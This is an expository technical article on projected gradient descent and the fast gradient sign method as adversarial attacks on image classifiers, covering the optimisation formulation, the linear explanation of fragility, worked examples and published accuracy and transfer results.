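# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial attack on neural networks

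## Adversarial examples and the fast gradient step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, on purpose, so that a neural network gets them wrong. Researchers use PGD to measure how well a network withstands such changes and to train networks that withstand them better. PGD repeats, in small steps, an older and simpler attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step. FGSM relies on a single approximation, which also helps explain PGD's strengths and failures.

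### The attack as a maximisation problem

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. These models take an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and return a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries. Images from ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, are usually 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 entries.

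A loss function L(θ, x, y) scores the output of a model with parameters θ on input x against the correct label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. If that probability is close to 1, the loss is close to 0; if it is one in ten, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and looks at how the loss changes when x changes. The input gradient g = ∇ₓL, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, describes this change to first order. Each entry of g is the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, can compute g with about as much computation as one training step on the same image.

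The attacker's changes to an input must be limited, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a truck should change the model's answer. The threat model defines what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know. PGD is a white-box attack, so the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can't, and must instead use a substitute model or the target's answers. The change added to the input is the perturbation δ, and its maximum allowed size is the budget ε. The most common measure of size is the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest absolute value of any entry of δ. Under the rule ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, the attacker may change every colour value at once, each by at most ε. Other norms give differently shaped sets of allowed perturbations.

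The most common perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows each value to shift by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The budget is only a rough stand-in for what a person would not notice. For example, sliding a whole photograph one pixel to the left can produce a very large ℓ∞ change that exceeds this budget, even though nobody would remark on it.

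With these pieces in place the attack becomes a problem in constrained optimisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formulation standard in the field. They noted that earlier attacks, including FGSM, are different attempts to solve the same maximisation problem. Attacks can therefore be compared by the loss they reach on a given image and budget, with a higher loss indicating a better attack.

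The attacker wants a wrong answer and uses the loss as a proxy for it. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the answer must be right. If the loss is above log k, where k is the number of classes, the correct class has less than 1/k of the probability, so the answer must be wrong. For ten classes, this threshold is about 2.30. Between the two thresholds, the answer can be right or wrong.

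An attacker cannot search every permitted perturbation. The permitted set is a box with one dimension per colour value, and for a CIFAR-10 image the box has 2^3072 corners, a number with 925 digits. An optimiser also cannot guarantee finding the highest loss, because the loss of a neural network lacks the regular shape, such as a single hill, that would make this possible.

### Robust accuracy and why an attack only bounds it

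Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An image counts only if the model correctly classifies both the image itself and every other point in the box around it.

If an attack finds a δ within the budget that changes the model's answer, that δ proves the image is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the model once. If the attack finds nothing, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a δ that works. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues, who use a strong ensemble of attacks, note that a more powerful attack not yet discovered could lower their figure. Running several attacks and counting only the images that survive all of them tightens the upper bound. A lower bound would require a proof that no δ in the box changes the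 answer.

Testing a network only with FGSM can greatly overstate its robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and tested it with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The FGSM result therefore overstates the network's robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and the true value could be below 45.8%.

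### The slower attack that came first

The term "adversarial example" for deep networks comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the problem the other way round. They fixed the error they wanted, a particular wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r (in Euclidean length) such that the model assigns l to x + r while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

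c·|r| + L(x + r, l), subject to x + r staying in the valid pixel range.

Lowering the second term pulls the image towards the label l, while the first term penalises distance with weight c. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. They also searched over c, because too high a value leaves the label unchanged and too low a value moves the image further than necessary. They describe this as a search for the smallest workable c, which cannot be quite what they meant, because a tiny c barely penalises distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate it as a search for the c that yields the closest adversarial image.

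The attack worked on every sample and every network that Szegedy and colleagues tried. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, an average distortion of 0.065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale reduced the accuracy of a small network with two hidden layers to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about fifteen times larger, made the digits hard for people to read, yet about half were still classified correctly. The direction of the change therefore mattered a great deal. They conjectured that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space that are so improbable that random sampling almost never hits one, but so densely scattered that there is one near practically every image.

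"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports an attack on a linear classifier with no hidden layers. An average distortion of 0.062 reduced its accuracy to 0%, making it about as fragile as the deep networks. This result fits badly with the idea that the complexity of deep networks causes adversarial examples.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the linear case as the key to the rest, and it gave them a much cheaper attack. The idea is to replace the loss near x with its first-order expansion,

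L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ over all entries. The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible inside the box. The problem then falls apart into one tiny problem per entry, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each entry separately. No product gᵢδᵢ can exceed |gᵢ|·ε, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Adding up the entries gives

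g·δ ≤ ε·(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁,

with equality at

δ = ε·sign(g).

FGSM computes the input gradient g once, keeps only the signs, and moves every colour value by the full budget ε in the direction of its sign. The predicted increase in loss is ε‖g‖₁. If a value leaves the valid range from 0 to 1, clipping it to the nearest bound is still the best choice for that value under the linear approximation.

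The fast gradient step uses only the signs of the gradient entries because moving every pixel by the full ε gives the largest predicted gain in loss under an ℓ∞ budget. For g = (0.5, −0.01, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.05 + 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.071. A step proportional to the gradient and scaled to fit the same box is (0.1, −0.002, 0.04), which gains only 0.058. The budget limits each pixel separately, so moving a weakly relevant pixel by the full ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

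### Where the step is exact

FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression with two classes. The model computes a score w·x + b from a weight vector w and a constant b. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x + b) is the margin and y is the label, either +1 or −1. The margin is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the model is more confident in it. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y·(w·δ). The loss depends on the input only through the margin and rises as the margin falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. By the same entry-by-entry argument, this is δ = −ε·y·sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The input gradient of the loss is a positive number times −y·w, so its sign is −y·sign(w) and the FGSM step equals this worst-case perturbation.

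The linear formula can still badly mispredict the gain in loss in this model. Suppose the margin is 4 and the budget can lower it by 6. The loss before the attack is 0.018, and the loss curve is almost flat there, so the formula predicts a gain of only 0.11. The margin actually drops to −2 and the loss rises to 2.13, a gain about twenty times the prediction. The step is still optimal because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, which don't change along the way.

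With three or more classes, FGSM can fail even on a linear model. For example, suppose an input value can change by δ between −1 and 1, the correct class always scores 0, and two rival classes, A and B, score −2 + 1.8δ and −3 − 4δ. At δ = 0, A scores higher than B and contributes more to the loss gradient, which is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1. There A scores only −0.2, and the model is still correct. At δ = −1, B would have scored 1 and the model would have misclassified the input. The underlying difficulty, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, is that a single perturbation can rarely align with the weight vectors of all the classes at once.

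### The linear explanation

In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues made the larger claim that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions in a space with very many dimensions. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

The argument starts with a single linear unit, which outputs w·x. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the output to w·x + w·δ. If the attacker chooses δ = ε·sign(w), the output increases by ε‖w‖₁, or εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is ε regardless of n, but the increase in output is proportional to n. Each input contributes a negligible amount, and these amounts add up because they all have the same sign.

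If a unit computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01, then changing one value by ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, shifts the output by 0.000314. Changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by 0.96. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be 0.017. This is smaller by a factor of √3072, about 55, which is why random noise is a weak attack. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values and weights of the same size, the shift is 47 when the changes match the signs of the weights and typically 0.12 when they are random.

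The comparison across image sizes slightly overstates the effect, since a model that takes more pixels as input would normally have smaller weights. If the Euclidean length of w is instead fixed at 1, with weights of equal size, the aligned shift grows with the square root of n, from 1.7 for CIFAR-10 to 12 for ImageNet. Fixing the length slows the growth but doesn't change the advantage of alignment over chance.

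The model's answer flips only when the shift, ε‖w‖₁, exceeds the distance of the original score from zero, so even a large shift can fail against a confident enough model. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows why this distance may be small in an idealised case. If the weight vector points in a random direction, then in high dimension the score w·x is likely to be small compared with the lengths of w and x, and a small perturbation is enough to reverse its sign. The perturbation must also leave the true label unchanged. Such a perturbation exists whenever the image lies further from the true boundary between the classes than from the model's boundary. If the two boundaries run at a large angle to each other, it exists even when the image lies closer to the true one. Trained weights are not random relative to the images, so this result shows how high dimension can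 produce fragility, but not how much of the fragility of real networks it accounts for.

Extending the argument from linear units to deep networks is a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues first supported it by noting that engineers build networks from near-linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions. Even networks with S-shaped units work best when most units stay in the straight middle part of the curve.

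Their main evidence was that an attack derived by assuming linearity works on nonlinear networks. The table gives the networks' error rates on FGSM examples.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Shallow softmax (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
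| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These figures are from 2014, for undefended networks, and the budgets differ from modern ones. The logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack. A budget of 0.25 is about eight times 8/255, which the paper justified on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. The paper's only demonstration on a full-sized photograph used a budget of 0.007, which changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google.

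The RBF row is the most informative about the hypothesis because RBF units, which respond only to inputs close to a stored template, are highly nonlinear. The attack still fooled the RBF network on more than half of the digits, but the network's confidence in its wrong answers was very low. The network was also a weak classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity.

The group also examined the shape of the adversarial region by moving one digit varying distances along its FGSM direction and plotting the ten class scores. The plots consisted of long, nearly straight segments, and the network misclassified the digit over a wide range of distances. This is evidence against the view that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets. An attacker can find one with a roughly correct direction and a long enough step.

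By 2016 this had become the standard account. Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe it as "currently generally accepted" in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, which proposes a different account.

### How linear are the networks?

Theory supports the hypothesis for at least one class of networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer and random weights, on inputs of length √d, where d is the input dimension. With high probability, the output and its gradient both have magnitude about 1. For smooth activation functions, the curvature is only about 1/√d, so the gradient hardly changes over a step whose length does not depend on d, and such a step along the gradient is enough to change the output's sign. For d = 3,072, the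 input has length 55, so the required step is about 2% of that length, up to a constant factor. The paper proves a similar result for ReLU networks that are wider than the input dimension. The theorems do not cover trained networks, because they assume random weights, and their step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

Measurements on trained networks look less favourable to the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm that finds exactly where a straight line crosses between regions, and applied it to the line from an image to its FGSM version. Under the strictest reading of the linear explanation, both ends should lie in the same region. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of equal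 length in a random direction. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that a roughly constant gradient would be enough for the explanation to hold, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line. These differed by more than 250% on average, and they concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

That seems right for the strict reading. The 250% figure is harder to interpret for the attack, because it mixes changes in the gradient's size with changes in its signs, and the FGSM step uses only the signs. In the logistic example above, the gradient grows almost fifty-fold from the start of the step to its end, and the step is still the best one possible. The number of signs that flip during the step would be a more relevant measure.

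There is no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They propose that networks are fragile because they store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation, in which the set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, so any image lies close to every class. Whichever explanation is right, FGSM needs only that the gradient at x remains a usable guide across the box.

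### Why one step can succeed and still miss the worst case

An attacker can fool a model by pushing the loss past some threshold, but finding the worst case means finding the point with the highest loss in the entire box. This is why an attacker can need more than one step even if networks are close to linear.

If no entry of the input gradient changes sign anywhere in the box, the loss is monotonic in each colour value and the FGSM corner is the maximum. Near-linearity keeps most of these signs fixed, but not all. For the unit with 3,072 equal weights, the best perturbation shifts the output by 0.96. If the attacker has the wrong sign for one pixel value in five, each wrong entry cancels a right one, which leaves three fifths of the shift, or 0.58, still more than thirty times what random signs achieve. This is enough to move an image whose score lies 0.3 from the boundary across it, but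 not an image at 0.8, although the best perturbation in the box would move that one across too.

Mądry and colleagues report that when the budget ε is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those PGD finds. At larger budgets, the results of the two attacks differ more. In their CIFAR-10 measurements, accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower under 20 steps than under one, so for at least 10.3% of the test images, the single step missed an adversarial example that was within the budget. Each of the 20 steps was shorter than the single step and used a newly computed gradient.

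## How repeated small steps correct for non-linearity

FGSM uses one input gradient for the whole distance ε, although a gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. PGD computes a new gradient after each short step. A twenty-step attack needs twenty gradients, so it takes about twenty times as long as FGSM.

### The algorithm line by line

For an ℓ∞ budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T, the attack runs as follows.

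1. Start at the original image, x₀ = x. (PGD usually starts at a random point in the box around x instead.)
2. Compute the input gradient gₜ = ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) at the current point xₜ.
3. Add α·sign(gₜ) to xₜ, which moves every colour value by α in the direction that should raise the loss.
4. Clip each colour value to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. The result is xₜ₊₁.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until T steps are complete, then give the final image to the model.

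The limits in line 4 always refer to the original image, so the total change stays within ε however many steps the attack takes. Suppose a colour value is 250 on the 0-to-255 scale and ε is 8. The attack may move it anywhere from 242 to 255, because 258 is outside the valid range.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this procedure as the basic iterative method (BIM), which starts at the clean image. They used a step size of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule of thumb to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the box while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

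Mądry and colleagues wrote the same iteration for any set S of allowed perturbations:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set x + S to the nearest point inside it. When the set is a box, projection is the same as clipping. The attack increases the loss L, but it is called "descent" because gradient ascent on L is the same as gradient descent on −L.

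This formula has the gradient at x in the original 2017 preprint and at xₜ in the conference version by Mądry and colleagues. With the gradient fixed at x, the attack would add the same signs at every step, move in a straight line to the FGSM corner and stay there. All of the improvement over FGSM comes from recomputing the gradient at each step.

Each step of an iterative attack still relies on a linear approximation of the loss, but over a distance of α instead of ε. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore goes too far in stating that iterative methods "typically do not rely on any approximation of the model".

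### How much error the small steps remove

Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the i-th entry of the gradient changes as the j-th colour value rises. If H is zero everywhere, the gradient never changes and FGSM is exact. Otherwise, for a step of size α along a sign vector s (a list of plus and minus ones), Taylor's theorem gives

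L(x + αs) − L(x) = α(g·s) + ½α²(sᵀHs),

with H evaluated at some point between x and x + αs. The term α(g·s) is the gain that the gradient predicts, and ½α²(sᵀHs) is the linearisation error.

Suppose the loss is smooth and |sᵀHs| ≤ C for every sign vector s at every point in the box. A single step of size ε can then misjudge the gain by ½Cε². If the attacker instead takes T steps of size α = ε/T, each step misjudges its own gain by at most ½Cα², and the T errors add up to at most

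T · ½Cα² = ½Cεα = ½Cε²/T.

The error bound for T steps of size ε/T is T times smaller than the bound for a single step of size ε, because halving the step size doubles the number of steps but quarters the error bound for each one. The argument assumes that no colour value reaches either end of the pixel range during the steps. The ε limit has no effect, because T steps of size ε/T can't move any value by more than ε.

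The constant C can be large for images. A sign vector with n entries has Euclidean length √n, so C can be as large as nλ, where λ is the largest absolute curvature of the loss in any direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, ½nε² is about 1.5, so one step can be wrong by up to about 1.5λ, and twenty steps by up to about 0.08λ in total. These are worst cases, in which the sign vector points in the direction of greatest curvature. A step that changes every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, and the gradient can change direction considerably over that distance.

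The same formula gives a condition under which a step must raise the loss. The predicted gain is α‖g‖₁ and the error is at most ½Cα², so the loss rises whenever ‖g‖₁ is greater than ½Cα. For FGSM's single step of size ε, the threshold is ½Cε, T times as high. Small steps can therefore keep raising the loss where the gradient is too small to guarantee that a full-sized step would.

### A worked example with two inputs

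Take an input with only two values, a budget of ε = 1, and the loss

L(δ₁, δ₂) = δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂.

Its gradient is (1 − 2δ₂, 0.5 − 2δ₁). At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0.5). Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The gradient predicts a gain of 1.5, but the actual loss at (1, 1) is 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the attack has lowered the loss below its value on the clean input.

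Each input on its own does raise the loss when it rises. The term −2δ₁δ₂ penalises raising both together, and the gradient at the origin contains no trace of it. With α = 0.2, the iteration meets this term early:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
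| 3 | (0.2, −0.3) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.7) | (0.8, 0) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 5 | (1, −1.1) | (1, −0.2) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

The first two steps go in the same direction as FGSM. Once δ₁ passes 0.25, the gradient for δ₂ is negative, so from the third step on the attack lowers δ₂ instead of raising it. After five steps the loss is 1.3.

For this loss, sᵀHs is always 4 or −4, so C = 4. The bound for one step is ½ · 4 · 1 = 2, and FGSM's prediction is wrong by exactly that amount. The bound for five steps is 0.4. Each of the five predictions is wrong by 0.08; two are too high and three too low. These errors partly cancel, which the bound does not guarantee, so the predictions sum to 1.22 against a true gain of 1.30.

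The sixth step would move δ₁ to 1.2, but clipping holds it at 1. Meanwhile, δ₂ keeps falling by 0.2 per step, which adds 0.3 to the loss each time. After nine steps the attack reaches (1, −1), where the loss is 2.5. This is the maximum over the box. The loss is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so its maximum lies at a corner, and the other three corners give −0.5, 1.5 and −3.5.

A straight path from the centre of the box to its edge needs five steps of 0.2, but this path reversed direction in δ₂ and needed nearly twice as many. Under a rule like that of Kurakin and colleagues, which allows a quarter more steps than a straight path needs, the attack would have stopped after six steps with a loss of 1.6.

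### Kinks in ReLU networks

The derivation assumed a smooth loss, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within one of its linear regions, the only curvature in the loss comes from turning the scores into a probability and taking its logarithm. At the border between two regions, some unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps, though the loss stays continuous. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many such borders.

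Suppose the slope of the loss along a step changes by J at a kink. The gradient from the start of the step doesn't include this change, so the predicted gain is off by J times the distance left after the kink. That distance can be almost ε in a single step of size ε, but it is at most α in a step of size α, because the attack then computes a new gradient on the far side of the kink. Each kink therefore contributes an error of at most |J|α instead of |J|ε, which is smaller by the same factor of T as in the smooth case. The total error also depends on how many kinks the path crosses, and a path that turns may cross more of them than a straight one.

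Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, describe two ways in which a single ReLU can make the gradient mispredict a change in the loss. Suppose a ReLU's input is 0.01 and the loss falls by 2 for every unit of its output. The gradient predicts that reducing the input by 0.1 will raise the loss by 0.2, but the ReLU switches off after the first 0.01, so the loss rises by only 0.02. They call this "over transmission". In the opposite case, "wrong blocking", the input is −0.01 and the loss would rise by 2 for every unit of output. The gradient is zero because the ReLU is off, yet raising the input by 0.1 would switch it on and raise the loss by 0.18.

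Repeated steps correct over transmission well because once the unit is off, the next gradient excludes it, and the attack can use signs that suit the units still active. Wrong blocking is harder to correct because the unit's gradient stays at zero until steps taken for other units happen to push its input above zero. Those steps may instead push its input further below zero.

Liu and colleagues altered the backward pass to correct the small share of units where each problem was worst, then measured how large a perturbation each attack needed on 1,000 ImageNet images. The correction shortened FGSM's perturbations by 16.3% on Inception v3 and 18.7% on NASNet-A Mobile, but shortened the iterated attack's by only 3.8% and 6.9%. It helped FGSM more than the iterated attack on four of the five networks, as one would expect if recomputing the gradient already corrects part of the same problems.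 The exception was a network trained on adversarial examples, where the correction shortened FGSM's perturbations by 0.3% and the iterated attack's by 4.4%.

### What the bound leaves open

A small linearisation error makes each prediction along the path reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the path leads to the highest loss in the box, or even to a higher loss than FGSM finds. For example, an input with ε = 1 might have the loss L(δ) = 3δ − 8δ² + 6δ³, which has a local maximum near δ = 0.27, then dips, then climbs to its highest value of 1 at δ = 1. FGSM jumps from 0 to 1 and finds this highest value. The iteration with α = 0.2 moves to 0.2 and then to 0.4, where the slope is negative, so it goes back to 0.2. It then keeps alternating between these two points, with losses of 0.33 and 0.30. Smaller steps would only bring it closer to the local maximum.

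BIM can miss adversarial examples in real networks too. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3 network on ImageNet at ε = 16, and it still classified 25.9% of the images correctly under BIM. A targeted version of the iteration, which raises the probability of the class that the network considers least likely for the clean image, reduced accuracy to 0.7%. For at least a quarter of the images, then, the box contained an adversarial example that BIM missed. Step size can't explain the difference, because both attacks used the same step size and number of steps and differed only in the quantity they tried to increase.

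### One step against many on ordinary networks

Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM with PGD on two CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained only on unaltered images. Both were residual networks, a common type of image classifier in which connections skip over layers. The wide one had layers ten times wider than the simple one. With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, Mądry and colleagues measured these accuracies:

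| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

The single step missed an adversarial example for at least 29.2% of the test images on the wide network, compared with 10.3% on the adversarially trained network. Seven steps give nearly all of the improvement.

PGD also differs from FGSM in starting at a random point, which might by itself strengthen the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested this by making a small random change to each image before a single FGSM step. Accuracy fell to 25.1% for the wide network and 19.6% for the simple one. The random change strengthens the attack but accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between FGSM and seven-step PGD.

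For each of five images, they also plotted how the loss changes along the straight lines from the image to its FGSM version and to five PGD versions, each made with 100 steps. In some plots the loss rises faster along the FGSM line near the original image, but towards the edge of the box it is always higher along the PGD lines. FGSM can lead early because no direction in the box has a steeper slope at the starting point than the sign of the gradient. They even found adversarial perturbations δ for which g·δ is negative, so a linear estimate using the gradient g at the clean image would give a fall in the loss.

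On ImageNet, single-step results are enough to show that the linear prediction fails. If the loss were linear, the increase in loss from FGSM would be proportional to ε. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM's error rate on Inception v3 stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε increased sixteenfold, from 2 to 32. In their earlier experiments with the same type of network, accuracy under FGSM approached zero only at an ε of 128, half of the pixel range, where people couldn't recognise the images either. BIM did better than FGSM at every ε below 48.

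Small steps also help when the attacker wants the smallest perturbation that works. Liu and colleagues searched for a suitable step size for FGSM and ran the iterated attack for up to 100 steps of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. On Inception v3, the average Euclidean length of the perturbations was 26.6 for FGSM and 1.03 for the iterated attack. On VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, the lengths were 3.66 and 0.54.

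### Whether the correction carries over to other networks

All of these results come from white-box attacks, so the later gradients correct for the non-linearities of the one network under attack. If another network has different non-linearities, the correction might be useless or even harmful there, and the cruder FGSM direction might work better. Transfer experiments test this by computing adversarial examples on a source network and giving them to a different target network.

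Kurakin and colleagues tested how often adversarial examples transfer between four ImageNet networks at ε = 16. Two were copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, one was an Inception v3 with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, and one was the newer Inception v4. From 1,000 images, they selected those whose adversarial version fooled the network it was made on (the source) and counted how many of these also fooled another network (the target). 56% of the FGSM examples transferred between the two copies of Inception v3, against 46% of the BIM examples. FGSM examples transferred more often for all twelve pairs of different networks, by 10 to 21 percentage points. They concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice when the attacker can't read the target's parameters. They suggested, but did not test, that iterative methods overfit to the source's parameters.

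This became a common view. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020), for instance, calls it somewhat surprising that one-step attacks sometimes transfer better.

Mądry and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. They trained each target independently of the source, used ε = 8, and ran PGD for seven steps. The table shows the target's accuracy for networks trained on unaltered images, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

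| Source | Target | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | 32.9% | 6.6% |
| Simple | Wide | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| Wide | Simple | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| Wide | Wide | 21.3% | 0.0% |

PGD examples from the simple network reduced the wide network's accuracy to 10.9%, while FGSM with the wide network's own gradients reduced it only to 32.7%. Gradients from several points on the simple network were thus more useful than one gradient from the wide network, so most of the correction must come from something the two networks share. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps, Mądry and colleagues also found that PGD transferred better between two copies of a network, reducing accuracy to 26.0%, compared with 41.9% for FGSM.

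In the CIFAR-10 table, PGD examples made on one wide network oddly reduced another wide network's accuracy to 0.0%, while a seven-step attack using the target's own gradients reduced it only to 4.1%. FGSM shows the same pattern, with accuracy at 21.3% on transferred examples and 32.7% on examples made with the target's own gradients. Either the networks or settings differed between the two sets of measurements, or the target's own gradients were a poor guide on some images. The size of the transfer effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

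### Why the two groups disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how transfer is counted. Kurakin and colleagues' transfer rate covers only examples that fooled the source network, and BIM fools it on more images than FGSM does. Their Inception v3 network misclassifies about 22% of clean images. Its error rate was 65% under FGSM and 78% under BIM, so FGSM turned about 43 correct answers per hundred images into wrong ones, and BIM about 56. FGSM's transfer rate of 56% therefore gives about 24 transferred examples per hundred images, and BIM's rate of 46% gives about 26. BIM's rate is lower partly because it includes the additional images BIM succeeded on, which were presumably harder.

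An attacker who alters every available image cares about the target's total error rate, which Kurakin and colleagues also measured. FGSM's lead over BIM is narrower on this measure, but BIM does not overtake it. For transfer between the two Inception v3 copies, the error rate was 52% with FGSM and 51% with BIM, and over all twelve pairs FGSM led by 1 to 10 percentage points. The gap is wider when an error counts only if the correct class is missing from the target's five highest-ranked classes. For the same two copies, the error rates were then 28% and 17%.

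The number of steps probably explains more. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, note that work on transfer usually sets the number of steps to ε/α, just enough to reach the edge of the box in a straight line. With so few steps, a colour value whose gradient changes sign along the way ends up inside the box. FGSM moves every value to the edge, so its perturbation has the greatest Euclidean length the box allows. In the two-input example, the perturbation has length 1.02 after five steps and reaches FGSM's 1.41 only at the ninth.

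Zhang and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps separately, computing adversarial examples on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 and testing them on several other networks at ε = 16/255. Transfer improved as they added steps, and with enough steps the iterated attack transferred better than FGSM. If long runs overfitted to the source network, extra steps should have made transfer worse. Transfer rose and fell with the length of the perturbation, but length can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM's perturbation is already as long as ε allows and the iterated attack still transferred better.

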